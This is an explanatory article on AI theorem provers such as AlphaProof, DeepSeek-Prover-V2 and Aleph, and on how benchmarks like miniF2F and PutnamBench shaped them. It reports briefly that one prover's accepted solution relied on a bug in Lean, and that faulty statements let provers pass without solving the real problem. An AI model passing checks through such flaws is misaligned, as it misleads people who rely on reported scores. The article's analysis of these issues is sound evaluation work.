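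Google DeepMind used about 100,000 TPU-days over the course of the project to translate human problems into Lean, and about 80,000 for the main reinforcement learning, in which AlphaProof learned to solve them.

A further 3,500 statements came directly from people. They include the translator's seed examples, a collection Polu and colleagues assembled for their own prover, and Putnam problems from outside the test set. Machine translations outnumber them 23,000 to one, so their direct effect on the prover was probably slight. Wrong or trivial statements would have been much rarer among them, though.

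### How AlphaProof learns from the problems

A scheduler picks a statement and decides at random, with equal chances, whether AlphaProof should try to prove or disprove it. AlphaProof then builds a tree of the goals it can reach. In each round of the search, called a simulation, the program starts at the original statement and moves down the tree by choosing the tactic with the highest score at every goal. When it reaches a goal it has not yet explored, the network samples six tactics and Lean tries them. The network's estimate of the remaining steps then updates the scores further up. Apart from some details, the score of a tactic is

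Q + c · P · √N / (n + 1),

where N is the number of earlier visits to the goal and n is the number of times the search chose this tactic there. The second term favours tactics that the search has rarely tried, and c sets how strongly. Q is 0.99ᵏ⁻¹, where k is the estimated number of steps to the end of the proof if it continues with this tactic. A tactic that should finish the proof at once gets Q = 1, and one that should start an 11-step ending gets about 0.90.

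P comes from the probability that the network gives the tactic, but the settings that Hubert and colleagues list greatly shrink the differences between tactics. A tactic with a probability of 50% gets P = 0.997, and one with 0.1% gets 0.966. The network must therefore guide the search mainly through the tactics it proposes and its estimates of length.

Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so shorter proofs score better. If a tactic splits the goal into several parts, only the longest part counts. A split into parts of 3 and 10 steps counts as 10, and a split into 6 and 7 counts as 7, although both add up to 13. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule over the more natural sum of the parts because it encourages AlphaProof to split problems evenly. The reward does not depend on whether people can follow the proof or on how much text each tactic contains, which may be one reason why AlphaProof crams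 so much into a single line.

Its proof of the 2020 problem has just two tactics. The first brings in the weighted inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which is a theorem in Mathlib. AlphaProof uses the four numbers as their own weights, which is possible because they add up to 1, and gets

aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d².

It is then enough to show that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)(a² + b² + c² + d²) is less than 1. For this, AlphaProof calls `nlinarith`, a tactic that multiplies known facts together and looks for a combination that gives the desired inequality. Its hints include the cubes of a − b, b − c, c − d and 1 − a. AlphaProof had to find the right theorem and weights and some useful hints, but people had already proved the theorem and written the tactic.

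AlphaProof learns from successful proofs and disproofs and discards failed attempts. The scheduler also uses past results to weight each statement when choosing what to attempt next. "Interesting" statements, which AlphaProof has attempted fewer than eight times or has attempted more often with mixed success, have a weight of 1.0. The weight is 0.1 for a statement that AlphaProof keeps failing to settle, 0.001 for one it has proved twelve times in a row, and 0 for one it has disproved, which is never attempted again. AlphaProof therefore spends most of its practice on problems at the edge of its ability. The budget for an attempt starts at 250 simulations and grows by 17% for each recent failure, up to 16,000.

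A beautiful olympiad problem and a garbled translation have the same priority if AlphaProof's results on them are equally mixed, so human taste plays no part in how problems are prioritized. TongGeometry's designers, by contrast, used olympiad problems to direct its search for theorems. Hubert and colleagues call it an open question how to give AI a sense of what is interesting or beautiful in mathematics.

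However, the scheduler can only choose from its stock of problems, nearly all of which derive from problems that people thought worth setting. In the discussion that Wieser opened, Andy Jiang suggested that a system "in the true alphazero spirit" would receive only the Lean library and an instruction to prove theorems. AlphaProof also received the distribution of competition problems, which Jiang thought was probably easier but less likely to generalize.

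### Exercises for a single hard problem

If an ordinary search fails, AlphaProof can train further for that one problem, which Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini writes variants of the problem in Lean, using examples from the 791 human-curated pairs. The pairs illustrate strategies such as simplifying a problem, generalizing it, proposing a useful lemma or looking for an analogy. The team took the idea of working up to a hard problem through easier, related ones from *How to Solve It*, a guide to problem solving by the mathematician George Pólya.

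A simple variant of the 2020 problem would be to prove that (a + 2b) · aᵃ · bᵇ < 1 for two numbers a ≥ b > 0 with a + b = 1. The inequality of means reduces this to proving that (a + 2b)(a² + b²) < 1. Since a + b = 1, the right side equals (a + b)³. Expanding both sides and subtracting leaves a²b + 2ab² − b³ > 0, which is true because a ≥ b. Finding this argument gives a prover a good approach to try on the original problem with four numbers.

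Another program makes variants mechanically, by changing the assumptions or the goal. Promising variants, such as those whose text is close to the original, are used to generate more, for up to 15 rounds. This yields hundreds of thousands of statements for each target. A copy of AlphaProof trains on them with the same kind of loop as before until it solves the target or the compute budget runs out.

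People contributed little material here, but it affects what AlphaProof trains on. They decided what makes a helpful exercise and gave Gemini examples to follow. AlphaProof finds every proof itself. The paper reports that the quality and number of variants affect the results.

### Contest problems as a guide during development

Hubert and colleagues compared new versions of the translator with old ones on a separate development set of 50 IMO problems and 50 Putnam problems. Each version produced one Lean statement per problem. A panel of about three Lean experts judged whether each statement was correct and which of the two statements for each problem they preferred. The final version translated 60% of the IMO problems and 64% of the Putnam problems correctly.

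The supplement names all 100 problems on the translator's list, so they can be compared with the definitions of the final benchmarks. One benchmark, formal-imo, consists of 258 past non-geometry IMO problems. All 50 IMO problems on the list fit this definition, but one can't be in the benchmark because the team never wrote it in Lean. That leaves up to 49 shared problems, about a fifth of the benchmark. The other benchmark, PutnamBench-test, has 189 problems from even-numbered years since 1990. Of the 50 Putnam problems on the list, 37 are from those years, which would also be about a fifth. Hubert and colleagues print proofs of three of these 37 in the supplement.

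The paper does not discuss this overlap, which is inferred from the list and the definitions. It concerns the translator, not the proofs on which the prover trained. By keeping the translator versions that did best on old IMO problems, the team may have skewed the 80 million training statements towards problems of that style, but this could not have given AlphaProof any solutions. Choosing between a few versions also carries very little information about any single problem, so the effect on the scores is probably small. All 50 IMO problems come from even-numbered years between 2000 and 2022, so problems from the odd years in between could serve as a control group to check this, and the paper shows AlphaProof's result on each problem.

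The three benchmarks on which the paper charts AlphaProof's progress during training (the validation half of miniF2F, formal-imo and PutnamBench-test) also appear in its final results. The paper does not say whether the team watched these progress curves during training, or used them to choose settings or decide when to stop.

Contest problems also influenced the Lean environment. The team added a few definitions, about 100 elementary theorems and some special tactics, partly to support IMO-style problems. One tactic simplifies expressions such as "the numerator of 3/4" to 3. The added theorems are few compared with all of Mathlib, but a prover may need an elementary fact very often. Many of the additions have since become part of Mathlib, which suggests that they were useful beyond contests and makes them available to later provers.

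People also had to choose how to write the test statements. According to *The formal-imo benchmark*, Google's documentation for the problem collection, the statements come from Google staff, miniF2F and an archive attached to Mathlib. If a problem involves 12 people, for instance, the Lean version can use an abstract set with 12 members or the numbers from 0 to 11, and the benchmark uses both styles. When a problem introduces its own term, the definition goes inside the theorem, mainly because miniF2F did it that way.

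This last convention may have affected which problems the benchmark contains. The IMO problem that the team never formalized is Problem 3 of 2012, a guessing game against a liar. Myers (2025), in *formal-imo (discussion)*, estimates that he could state it in an hour or two if he could freely use separate definitions. Eric Wieser of Google DeepMind replied that a correct formalization had not been worth the time.

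### The results, and why combinatorics lags behind

AlphaProof's scores rise steadily with computing power. Hubert and colleagues report the following results, where the columns for the three subjects are parts of formal-imo and the miniF2F figures are for a corrected version of that benchmark:

| Budget per problem | formal-imo | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics | PutnamBench-test | miniF2F-test |
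|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% | 27.9% | 96.3% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% | 39.4% | 97.7% |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% | 45.5% | 97.5% |
| Test-time training, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% | 56.1% | 99.6% |

In the last row, the formal-imo test alone used about 125,000 TPU-days (500 for each of roughly 250 problems), more than the whole of the main reinforcement learning. The score of 43.7% is a better measure of what AlphaProof could do before it trained on variants of the test problems. Newer provers have done better on contest problems. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), two systems have solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition in Lean.

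AlphaProof solved about three quarters of the IMO problems in algebra and number theory but only a fifth of those in combinatorics. One possible explanation is that translation errors may have left it with few good combinatorics problems to practise on. On the 50 IMO problems in its development set, the translator correctly translated 81.3% of the algebra problems, 76.9% of the number theory problems and 33.3% of the combinatorics problems. These errors cannot have affected the test statements, because experts wrote those by hand.

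The Putnam results fit this explanation too. The translator did best in number theory (72.7%), then algebra (61.9%), then geometry (54.6%), and the prover's scores with the largest budget followed the same order (66.7%, 61.5% and 35.0%). But the samples are small. In combinatorics, 7 of 21 translations were correct, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 55%.

Translation also may not explain the whole gap, because the translator made about 80 attempts at each training problem on average. If each attempt had an independent one-in-three chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one correct statement 87% of the time. The attempts were surely not independent, since the translator will fail repeatedly on a problem that is awkward to express. Still, the share of combinatorics problems with at least one good translation was probably well above a third.

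Test-time training is a better check, because it starts from the expert's Lean statement and generates variants directly in Lean, without the translator. It helped combinatorics the least, though it should have helped it the most if a shortage of good statements were the main problem. Going from 12 TPU-hours of search to 500 TPU-days of test-time training added solutions equal to 42% of the algebra problems that search had left unsolved, 37% of those in number theory and 8% of those in combinatorics. The comparison is imperfect because test-time training starts from a network that is already weak in combinatorics and may prove too few of the variants to learn from them.

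A more likely explanation is that combinatorics is hard to write in Lean, which would hamper both the translator and the prover. In the 2024 discussion, one of the Lean experts who had helped Google DeepMind said that combinatorics problems and their solutions are very hard for humans to formalize too. Myers estimates that stating the liar's game formally might take him an hour or two, but that writing a formal solution would quite likely take several days. Bad translations probably account for some of AlphaProof's weakness in combinatorics, but better ones would not have made the proofs any shorter.

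### Why geometry was left out

AlphaProof could work with some geometry. One of the printed proofs solves a 1996 Putnam problem about two circles with radii 1 and 3 and centres 10 apart. The task is to find all midpoints of segments that join a point on one circle to a point on the other. AlphaProof proved that these midpoints form a ring with inner radius 1 and outer radius 2. Mathlib had the points, distances, midpoints and circles that this problem needs.

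Hubert and colleagues say that Mathlib at the time lacked concepts used in olympiad geometry, such as incircles and congruence, which made many of the problems impractical even to state. Without a definition of the incircle, whoever writes the Lean version has to describe it in more basic terms, for example as the circle inside the triangle that touches all three sides. The prover would then have to derive every elementary property of incircles before it could start on the actual problem. In November 2025, Myers still listed polygons, areas, angle bisectors and arcs of circles among the missing definitions.

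The team could have tried to fill these gaps in geometry, as it did for other subjects with its 100 theorems, but it had AlphaGeometry2 and used that instead. In a 2024 discussion opened by Wieser, Myers observed more generally that most people who write benchmarks don't build Mathlib, so they tend to leave out whatever the library cannot yet express.

Which problems count as geometry is also a matter of judgement. Myers points to a 1995 IMO problem that the team left out, although he considers it no more geometrical than others that it included. He also recalls that when his committee prepared the 2019 shortlist, it classed one problem as geometry for a time before moving it to combinatorics. The labels can depend on how many good problems the committee has in each subject, and the scores for each subject depend on the labels.

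Lean itself was not the obstacle, since MechGeo later proved past IMO geometry problems with Lean as its checker.

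## How has the miniF2F benchmark steered the provers built since 2021?

Before 2021, most developers tested a prover on theorems they had set aside from one proof assistant's library, so nobody could compare results across systems. *MiniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021) offered 488 contest problems and exercises as a common test, and AlphaProof's developers later reported results on it. "F2F" stands for "formal-to-formal", the format of the IMO Grand Challenge, in which a prover receives a formal statement and returns a formal proof.

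### What the benchmark contains

Only 20 of the 244 statements in each half of miniF2F come from the IMO. Another 45 come from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), which are multiple-choice contests for schools, and 15 from the harder American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The largest group, 130 statements, comes from MATH, a dataset of exercises in ordinary language with five levels of difficulty. The remaining 34 are exercises in algebra, number theory and induction that the team added. A prover could therefore score 67% without solving any problem from the AMC, AIME or IMO.

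Zheng and colleagues concentrated on algebra, number theory and inequalities because most proof assistants had little support for geometry and combinatorics. They translated every statement by hand, at about 15 minutes each. Some problems did not fit the format. They dropped word problems when most of the difficulty was in putting them into formal language. For multiple-choice questions, they stated only the right answer. For "find all…" problems, they wrote the answer into the statement, which they concede can make those problems much easier.

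The miniF2F team split the statements at random within each source and level of difficulty, so the validation and test halves are as alike as possible. The same people also translated both halves in the same style. The test half is therefore a fair but narrow check on a prover that trains on the validation half. Such a prover has practised on exactly the kind of problem in the test, so a high score is little evidence that it can solve other kinds.

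The first results showed how much Lean's tactics matter on these problems. A program that tries a fixed list of 17 tactics, without any learning, proved 44 of the 244 test statements (18%). GPT-f, OpenAI's language-model prover, proved 24.6% with one attempt per problem. The same method scored 1.3% in Metamath, a formal language without tactics. One problem is to show that ab ≤ 1 if a² + b² = 2. In Lean, GPT-f used `nlinarith` with the hint that (a − b)² is never negative, which gives 2ab ≤ a² + b² = 2. In Metamath it found no proof, because the same argument takes very many small steps. Polu and colleagues later gave the benefit of such tactics on miniF2F as a reason for choosing Lean over Metamath.

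### A curriculum named after the test

All three creators of miniF2F also worked on the expert-iteration project that Polu led at OpenAI. Mathlib consists mostly of general theorems and contains very few exercises, so the team reasoned that a prover would do better on miniF2F if it practised on problems more like those in the benchmark. They wrote 327 such statements in Lean by hand, taking 302 from two textbooks for students preparing for contests such as the AMC and AIME, and 25 from the hardest category of problems in MATH's training set. The team called this set "miniF2F-curriculum" and checked that it shared no problems with miniF2F.

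They also generated 5,600 inequalities with a program that combines well-known ones, such as the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. One setting controls how deeply the program nests them and another how complicated the expressions are. A model trained by expert iteration proved six of the most deeply nested inequalities. The same starting model without retraining between rounds proved none of them, however many attempts it made.

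The extra curriculum had little effect on miniF2F scores. With 64 attempts per problem, the prover solved 36.6% of the test half. A version trained only on Mathlib statements, with somewhat less computing power, solved 35.2%, or about three fewer problems. On the validation half the scores were 47.3% and 44.1%, and on Mathlib's own test theorems the prover with the extra curriculum scored slightly lower (76.3% against 77.1%). Differences this small could easily be chance. The prover proved only 100 of the 327 handwritten statements, so it had few new proofs to learn from.

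### Contest problems by the hundred thousand

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried the same idea on a far larger scale. In *DeepSeek-Prover*, Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024) collected 869,659 problems from websites with school and undergraduate exercises, exams and competitions. They chose these problems because explicit conditions and a clear goal make them easier to translate into Lean than advanced mathematics. Most were in algebra and number theory, as in miniF2F.

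A language model translated the problems, and many of the resulting statements were too easy or meaningless. To remove the easy ones, the team had the model grade each statement from "excellent" to "poor", guided by examples from miniF2F's validation half. The model had to judge whether a statement would interest the Lean community, using criteria that included relevance to current research and links to physics or biology. These are strange criteria for school exercises, but the team reports that the grades closely matched human judgement.

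The model tried to derive a falsehood from each statement's assumptions, to find any that were contradictory. After both filters, 712,073 statements remained. At least 20% of these were still false, so the prover tried to prove each statement and its negation in parallel and stopped when it had proved either. The team then trained the model on the proofs and repeated the whole process.

Xin and colleagues tested whether grading the statements helped by training one model on proofs of highly graded statements and another on an equal amount of data with low grades. The first solved 42.6% of the test half and the second 38.1%, a difference of 11 problems. On the validation half, which had supplied the examples for the grader, the difference was 18 problems. The source of the training data seems to have mattered more. A model trained on Mathlib proofs scored 31.2% and one trained on translated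 problems scored 42.6%, although the translated problems also provided 13 times as much text.

The paper gives test scores for more than a dozen versions of the model. This does not prove that the team used the test half to choose between them, but it had the results. It stopped the cycle of translation and training when further rounds brought no gains, and it reports scores on both halves after every round:

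| Round | Validation half | Test half | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.1% | 34.0% | 4.1 |
| 1 | 45.1% | 39.3% | 5.8 |
| 2 | 49.2% | 41.4% | 7.8 |
| 3 | 54.5% | 45.1% | 9.4 |
| 4 | 59.4% | 46.3% | 13.1 |

The widening gap needs an explanation, because the benchmark's two halves should be equally hard. GPT-f first solved 29.3% of one and 29.2% of the other. The gap is too large to come simply from selecting the version that scored best. A score near 50% on 244 problems has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, so keeping the highest-scoring of five equally good versions would inflate the result by only about four points.

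The gap between validation and test scores may be partly an accident of the split. If the validation half contains more problems of middling difficulty, weak provers will do equally well on both halves and better ones will pull ahead on validation. Polu and colleagues' model already scored 41.2% on validation and 33.6% on test before it was trained on any contest-style curriculum, which supports this explanation. Alternatively, some validation problems may have been among those collected from the web. The published figures are not enough to tell these explanations apart, but they show that progress on the validation half, which developers watch, can greatly overstate progress on the test half.

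### Practising on the validation half

By 2025, developers were using miniF2F more directly. *Kimina-Prover Preview* (2025) describes a prover built from Qwen2.5-72B, a general language model. Its developers took problems from NuminaMath, a large collection of mathematics problems in ordinary language, but left out geometry and combinatorics. They trained their translator partly on miniF2F statements and tracked the prover's accuracy on the benchmark during training. They also removed problems that overlapped with the benchmark's test half. Mathlib had been the main source of training proofs for Polu's team three years earlier, but Kimina's developers found that data from it hurt their prover.

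Leaving out geometry and combinatorics barely lowers a prover's score on miniF2F, which has very little of either. But developers may have left them out for the same reason the benchmark's creators did, which is that these subjects are hard to express in Lean. The benchmark may not have caused the omission, but it gave developers no reason to correct it.

The second version of DeepSeek's prover went further and trained on the validation half of miniF2F. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, had DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, plan each proof in words and then write it in Lean as a series of intermediate claims. Each claim ended in `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A much smaller prover then tried to fill the gaps one at a time. When it filled all of them, the team joined the pieces into a complete proof, added DeepSeek-V3's reasoning, and used the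 result as a training example for the final model.

The team also turned each intermediate claim into two new training problems, one with the earlier claims as assumptions and one without them. They did this to solve harder problems from miniF2F's validation half, and they reserved the test half for evaluation. A single contest problem could therefore supply many easier ones, much like AlphaProof's variants. The other training problems came from machine translation and public datasets.

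With up to 8,192 attempts per problem, the largest model solved 88.9% of the test half. Ren and colleagues break the results down by source:

| Source | Statements in each half | Solved, validation half | Solved, test half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 130 | 127 | 128 |
| Team's own exercises | 34 | 34 | 30 |
| AMC | 45 | 39 | 35 |
| AIME | 15 | 12 | 14 |
| IMO | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 244 | 222 | 217 |

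On the contest problems, the prover solved 61 of 80 in the validation half, which it had practised on, and 59 of 80 in the test half. If it had mainly memorized the practice problems, it would have done much better on the validation half, so whatever it learned there was also useful on the test half. Ren and colleagues do not report a version trained without the validation half, so how much that training contributed to the 88.9% is unknown.

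The same model did much worse on other kinds of mathematics. With 1,024 attempts per problem, it solved 86.6% of miniF2F's test half, but 37.1% of a set of undergraduate textbook problems and 49 of the 658 problems then in PutnamBench (7.4%). On CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, it solved 12 of the 77 that the team could use, with 16 attempts each. Ren and colleagues note that the model trained mainly on number theory and algebra. Most of these problems are also harder than miniF2F's, so the drop does not measure how narrow the training was. When the team selected recent AIME problems for its own benchmark, it excluded geometry, combinatorics and counting because they can be cumbersome to express in Lean, much as Zheng and colleagues had limited miniF2F for practical reasons in 2021.

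### From 29% to 99.6%

Later provers solved nearly all of the benchmark's problems. *Goedel-Architect* (2026) lists scores of 92.6% for Goedel-Prover-V2, 97.1% for LongCat-Flash-Prover and 99.6% for Seed-Prover. Seed-Prover's score, 243 of the 244 problems, equals AlphaProof's best result. *Seed-Prover* describes a model that proves useful lemmas first and then revises its proof using Lean's feedback.

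| Prover | Year | Budget per miniF2F problem | miniF2F-test | PutnamBench | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-f | 2021 | 8 searches | 29.2% | – | Zheng and colleagues |
| GPT-f with a contest curriculum | 2022 | 64 searches | 36.6% | – | Polu and colleagues |
| Hypertree Proof Search | 2022 | 64 × 5,000 | 41.0% | – | Xin and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-Prover | 2024 | 65,536 proofs | 50.0% | – | Xin and colleagues |
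| Kimina-Prover Preview | 2025 | 8,192 proofs | 80.7% | – | *Kimina-Prover Preview* |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 2025 | 8,192 proofs | 88.9% | 7.4% | Ren and colleagues |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 2025 | 1,024 attempts | 92.6% | 13.0% | *Goedel-Architect* |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover | 2026 | 72 attempts | 97.1% | 41.5% | *Goedel-Architect* |
| Seed-Prover | 2025 | – | 99.6% | 50.4% | *Goedel-Architect* |

The rows show large progress, but small differences between them mean little, partly because attempts differ in size. In 2022 an attempt was a whole search, but for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 it is one complete proof and the reasoning before it, about 6,750 tokens on average. At that length, 8,192 attempts at one problem take about 55 million tokens.

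The number of attempts also changes the ranking. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scored 61.9% with one attempt, 82.4% with 32 and 88.9% with 8,192. Kimina-Prover Preview scored 68.9% with 32 attempts and 80.7% with 8,192. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solves many problems almost every time and others almost never. If every problem had the same 61.9% chance of success on each attempt, it would have solved about 98% of them within four attempts. The last few points therefore take many more attempts, and a 256-fold increase, from 32 to 8,192, added 16 problems.

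The problems also changed. Kimina's developers corrected eight statements, and Ren and colleagues used that version with a few further changes. If all eight were in the test half and unprovable as first written, no earlier prover could have scored above 96.7%. Errors in the statements are more widespread than these corrections suggest. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) reports that the formal and ordinary-language versions disagree for more than half of the problems. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) lists five widely used versions of miniF2F and notes that papers often fail to say which one they used. It also reports that one of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's miniF2F solutions relied on a bug in Lean.

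High scores on miniF2F soon stopped requiring a large model or specialized training. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports 86.1% for a model with 4 billion parameters, compared with 82.4% for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 at the same budget. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of the field by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), lists 95.9% for Delta-Prover, which uses the general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Once so many different systems could solve nearly all the problems, the benchmark could no longer help developers choose between designs.

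### PutnamBench fills up

Most developers of Lean provers turned to PutnamBench, which has 672 problems from the Putnam competition written in Lean. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *PutnamBench* page, the problems cover most of an undergraduate course, including analysis and abstract algebra. About 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. Unlike miniF2F, PutnamBench keeps these answers separate from the statements, so developers can test whether a prover finds the answer itself.

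Between them, the provers that the Texas team tried in 2024 solved less than 1% of the problems. GPT-4o, a general language model, produced one of the few successful proofs. It showed that every composite number ab can be written as xy + xz + yz + 1, with x, y and z positive whole numbers, by choosing x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1. The rest is routine, since (a − 1)(b − 1) + (a − 1) + (b − 1) + 1 = ab. Proofs of most other problems need several ideas like this choice, and often intermediate lemmas.

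Provers solved every problem in PutnamBench within about two years. Seed-Prover solved 50.4% of it in 2025, and its successor, Seed-Prover 1.5, solved 87.9%. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2025) reports that the company's system solved 637 of the 672 problems in December 2025, when the previous best on the leaderboard was 462 of 660. The count rose to 668 two weeks later (Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026)) and to all 672 in August 2026.

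The final result, 100% by Logical Intelligence's Aleph, shows how the stopping rule can affect a score. The company first gave Aleph up to $100 of computing per problem, then reran it on the unsolved problems with limits of $300 and $1,000, and finally allowed up to $500 more for the last few. The most expensive proof cost $1,468.74, and the average was $73.98. Aleph also proposed corrections to 28 faulty statements, which people checked and the benchmark's maintainers accepted. Lean checked the proofs, so they are valid however many runs they took. But because the company continued until every problem was solved, the 100% score is not a reliable estimate of how Aleph would do on new problems with a budget fixed in advance.

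Unlike miniF2F, PutnamBench has no official validation half. A developer who wants to know whether a change helps on Putnam problems has to set some aside, as the AlphaProof team did, or look at the test itself. The benchmark has also lost its early protection against contamination. The Texas team argued in 2024 that direct contamination was impossible because nobody had written formal proofs of the problems. By June 2026, *Beyond the Library* (2026) had to cut off its system's internet access to keep it from finding existing proofs.

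### Who leads in late 2026?

Five systems share first place on PutnamBench with 672 out of 672, according to the leaderboard data of 30 September 2026 reported in *Numina Fuse* (2026). Aleph Prover, Humanfia, Forall and a system from NEAR AI have that score in the category with answers, and Midas Prover has it in the category without answers.

Some of these dedicated proving systems use general-purpose models. NEAR AI's system, for example, uses DeepSeek V4. The dedicated systems now differ from general-purpose models mostly in the program around the model, which divides a theorem into lemmas, sends attempts to Lean and chooses what to try next. Aleph averaged 2,538 calls to Lean and 18 lemmas or theorems per problem.

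General-purpose models with less support have scored lower. In G-Research's *The Three Horsemen*, ordinary coding agents (language models that can edit files and run programs) solved 213 PutnamBench problems with the best set of instructions, around December 2025. According to May 2026 figures from Logical Intelligence, which has a product to promote, Aleph solved 14 of 41 research-level theorems, while the general-purpose models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 and 6. *Beyond the Library* used newer Claude models a month later, so the gap may have closed since.

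Developers have also begun to test provers on other problems. *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) evaluates a prover on graduate algebra, recent additions to Mathlib and olympiad problems, but not on miniF2F or PutnamBench. Anyone can submit hard problems to the new benchmark lean-eval, subject to review, with preference given to theorems that already have a published proof in ordinary language. Axiom Prover, a dedicated system, ranks first on lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* with 264 problems solved.

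Aleph's record suggests that a team no longer has to aim at contests to do well on them. Logical Intelligence says it built and fine-tuned Aleph to prove that computer code is correct, and that its strength on competition problems was a by-product. The choice of test problems still depends on Mathlib. Problems in lean-eval are meant to be ones that people can state mostly with Mathlib's existing definitions, plus "a page or so of additional setup".

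## Who decides what counts as a solved problem?

Lean's kernel checks proofs, but people must decide whether a formal statement matches the problem its author intended and under what conditions a proof counts as a success.

### How a translation can change a problem

Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and subtracting one from another must give a natural number, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give an example of the harm this can cause. A problem gives a quantity on day t as P = t² − 12t + 180, where t runs from 1 to 6, and asks on which day P equals 160. The answer is day 2, since 4 − 24 + 180 = 160.

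In the Lean version, t is a natural number and the subtraction comes first. On day 2, Lean gets 4 − 24 = 0 and then adds 180, so P is 180. Because t² is smaller than 12t on all six days, P is always 180. The formal statement that P = 160 exactly when t = 2 is therefore false, and no prover can prove it. Writing the same formula as t² + 180 − 12t would have avoided the error, because this subtraction never goes below zero.

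Other slips make a problem far too easy. An early version of CombiBench, the set of combinatorics problems on which DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did poorly, included an olympiad problem about an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is N. The translator expressed "shortest" by assuming that no natural number below N is a period. But in Lean 0 is a natural number, and shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 counts as a period of every word. The assumptions therefore contradict each other, and a prover can use the contradiction to prove the theorem without solving the original problem. CombiBench's maintainers have since corrected the statement.

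### What the audits found

Ospanov and colleagues compared the formal and ordinary-language versions of all 488 problems in miniF2F by hand and corrected more than 300 of the Lean statements. Sixteen had been unprovable, and another 169 were easier than the original problems. The researchers classed 81 of these easier statements as "excessively simplified". For example, a 1983 IMO problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal, but the Lean version left out the second part.

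The researchers released two corrected versions of miniF2F. In miniF2F-v2s, the statements still include the answers. In miniF2F-v2c, the IMO and AMC problems appear in their contest form, so a prover has to find the answer or pick it from the options.

They then tested whole systems that start from the problem in ordinary language, as a contestant does. An AI translator had up to 128 tries at writing each problem in Lean, and a prover had 32 attempts at the result. Ospanov and colleagues scored the outcome under two rules. One counts every proof that Lean accepts. The other, which they call the Olympiad setting, gives nothing for a proof of an excessively simplified statement. These are the results on the test half with the better of two translators and small versions of two provers:

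| Version of miniF2F | Goedel-Prover-V2, any accepted proof | Goedel-Prover-V2, Olympiad setting | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, any accepted proof | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Olympiad setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.5% | 49.2% | 69.7% | 40.2% |
| Corrected, answers supplied (v2s) | 74.2% | 69.7% | 63.5% | 60.2% |
| Corrected, contest form (v2c) | 65.6% | 61.5% | 55.7% | 52.5% |

For the same proofs on the original benchmark, Goedel-Prover-V2 scores more than 28 points lower under the stricter rule. On the corrected versions, the drop is less than five points. According to the paper's abstract, the corrections raise the best accuracy from 40% to 70%, but in the table these figures belong to different provers. Each prover alone gains about 20 points.

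The researchers also gave the provers miniF2F's own Lean statements, as most developers do. The corrections lowered the scores on this test, because more of the original statements had been too easy than too hard. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's small version fell from 73.4% on the original test half to 68.1% on v2s, or 13 problems. It solved 5 of the 13 test problems that had been unprovable, but 7 fewer of the 40 that had been mildly simplified and 10 fewer of the 45 that had been excessively simplified.

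Ammanamanchi and colleagues checked more by automating part of the work. Their programs search formal statements for risky patterns. If a statement subtracts b from a, for instance, a program tries to prove from the assumptions that b is no larger than a, and reports the subtraction only if it can't find a proof. Across 13 versions of five benchmarks, the programs produced 4,833 findings. Most are only warnings, but 398 come with machine-checked evidence of a defect, such as a counterexample or a proof that the assumptions contradict each other.

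These totals are a poor guide to how common errors are, because several of the 13 versions are copies of one another. More than half of the 398 certified defects (208) come from ProverBench, DeepSeek's own set of 325 problems, and nearly all of those involve axioms that somebody added to the problem files without proof. FormalMath, the largest benchmark, is a better guide, with 141 certified defects in 5,560 problems, or about one for every 40. The true rate is probably higher, since the programs cannot check whether a statement means the same as the original problem.

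To see how defects affect scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with certified defects. Two provers had solved none of the faulty versions, which were unprovable. After the corrections, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Defects instead raised scores on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate textbook problems. Its original version contains weakened statements, and the provers scored lower on a version in which people had repaired them. Errors that lower scores and errors that raise them can partly cancel out, so a plausible overall score is no evidence that the statements are sound.

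Careful correction by hand does not remove every error either. Ospanov and colleagues print an example from miniF2F-v2c in which the five options in the Lean statement differ from the five in the contest problem. Both sets include the right answer, so the theorem is still provable. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also report eight certified defects in each of the two corrected versions, including three counterexamples. Ospanov and colleagues say they supply a formal proof of every theorem, which conflicts with this report because a theorem with a proof cannot have a counterexample. Perhaps the two teams examined different releases.

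Developers often have a language model check translations, which is much cheaper than using human experts. Ospanov and colleagues found this unreliable, with errors in both directions. When a translator called Herald had 128 tries per problem, an AI judge approved 97.5% of its translations of the test half of miniF2F, while Lean experts approved 62.7%. With one try, the judge approved 49.6% and the experts 55.3%.

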